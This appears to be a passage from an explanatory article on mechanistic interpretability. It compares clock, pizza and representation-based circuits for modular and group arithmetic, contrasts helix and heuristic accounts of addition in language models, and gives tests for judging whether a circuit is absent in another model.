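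Ruling out the clock algorithm doesn't establish that a network uses the pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the fully accurate one-layer networks had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' criterion, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. The researchers left most of the other solutions unexplained.

### Same algorithm, different parts

Whether two networks use different algorithms also depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both implement versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. In the pizza network, one cluster of neurons responds to roughly every fourth number, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Other clusters have other spacings, and the clusters together identify the right answer.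 A plot of a clock network shows the same pattern. Porting this abstract claim from clock to pizza would succeed, but porting the claim about multiplying angles would fail.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found a similar split in a broader task. They trained networks to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two reorderings a and b, the network must output the single reordering c that has the same result as the two combined. The researchers propose this algorithm:

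1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab.

A set of matrices that works this way is called a representation, and a group has several basic ones. Modular addition is a special case where the matrices are rotations and each circle is one representation.

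Chughtai and colleagues tested networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four random seeds each. They report that every network followed the algorithm, but the representations it used varied from seed to seed. Of 50 further networks trained on the reorderings of five objects, most learned two representations and some learned more. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than simpler networks without attention.

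To see which representations a network uses, the researchers correlate its logits with the scores each representation predicts. In their main example, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.77 for two representations and zero for the rest. If someone porting the circuit looked for only those two in a network that had learned others, they would find nothing, even though the algorithm was the same. Comparing the correlations for all the representations would show that the networks differ only in which ones they use.

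The evidence for the shared algorithm is good but not conclusive. In the main example, the two predicted patterns explain 84.8% of the variation in the logits, but the pizza results show that a partly wrong formula can also fit well. The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing the product term for the more important representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing, while removing the terms for a and b alone did not raise it. The measurements that separate clocks from pizzas appeared only later that year.

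### Two accounts of arithmetic in language models

Two studies of nearly the same large pretrained models reached conclusions that sound incompatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use no general algorithm, only a "bag of heuristics".

| | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
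| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B |
| Problems | Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with five other tasks as a check | All four basic operations, with numbers up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B |
| Prompts | Instructions followed by the sum | The bare problem |
| Main test | Replace activations with values from a fitted curve | Switch off the neurons whose rules apply to the problem |

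The curve is a helix that combines a straight line, which tracks a number's size, with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10, for example, tracks the last digit. In GPT-J, replacing the first number's activation with its point on the helix raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no such effect.

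According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later blocks turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which would make the method a clock. They also report that the helix for a + b matters less in Llama 3.1 8B, and that the clock may be one of several methods in use.

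Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even. About 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers were enough for high faithfulness, and an automatic procedure assigned 91% of them to at least one rule. Switching off neurons whose rules apply to a problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply.

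This account is also incomplete. The researchers chose the types of rule by inspecting the neurons, so the list may reflect what people find easy to recognise. On average, more neurons applied to problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so counting rules doesn't predict success. The neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly smaller on the problems it got wrong.

The findings mostly describe different levels of the model, since the helix is about how it represents numbers and the rules are about what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to even numbers can detect them using the helix's circle of period 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons as waves with the helix's periods, which gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs. These results are compatible with the view of Nikankin and colleagues that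 such periodic features are only part of a more complex mechanism.

The disagreement is about whether the neurons together carry out one general procedure. One test would be to replace only the helix for a + b with the helix for a sum three higher, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the later layers rely on that helix, the answer should rise by three on nearly every problem. If the answer depends heavily on neurons that respond directly to a and b, the model should often still give the original answer.

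Neurons with simple rules in a new model are not evidence against the helix, and finding a helix does not support the claim that the model uses the clock. Both studies used models that store each tested number as one token, so neither account covers the extra steps Gemma 2 9B needs to combine separate digits.

### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Suspected cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Effects are erratic or exceed 100% | The model can't do the task | Check the logit difference on both prompts of each pair |
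| A change of wording moves the answer | The prompts don't isolate the variable | Rebuild the pairs so that only the variable changes |
| Patching a run with itself changes the logits, or contributions don't add up | Error in the code | Reproduce a published result in the source model |
| The source model fails the same test | The source claim is too narrow or wrong | Restate the claim and test it again in the source model |
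| No head matters alone, but all heads together do | Many heads share the role | Patch growing sets of heads, with random sets as controls |
| A head contributes directly, but its removal does little | Backup heads | Remove it while holding the suspected backups fixed |
| Everything above passes, and the candidates matter no more than controls | Another algorithm | Measure something on which the two algorithms disagree, such as the effect of a − b |

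### When "the circuit is absent" is a fair conclusion

A negative result supports this conclusion if all of the following hold:

- The target model does the task on the prompts in question, and the source circuit passes the same tests on matching prompts in the source model.
- The same code finds a mechanism that the target model is known to have, such as its induction heads. Otherwise a broken search would look like an absent circuit.
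- The search covered heads at every depth and in groups, and the researcher checked for compensation after each ablation.
- The confidence interval excludes the smallest effect that the researcher decided beforehand would count.

The conclusion then applies only to those prompts and to effects of at least that size. To claim that the model uses a different algorithm, the researcher also needs a rival account that predicts something the source circuit doesn't, and a measurement that supports the rival. The researcher should state which part of the claim failed. For example, the pizza network has the clock's circles but lacks its multiplication of angles, so reporting only that "the clock circuit is absent" would leave out the circles.
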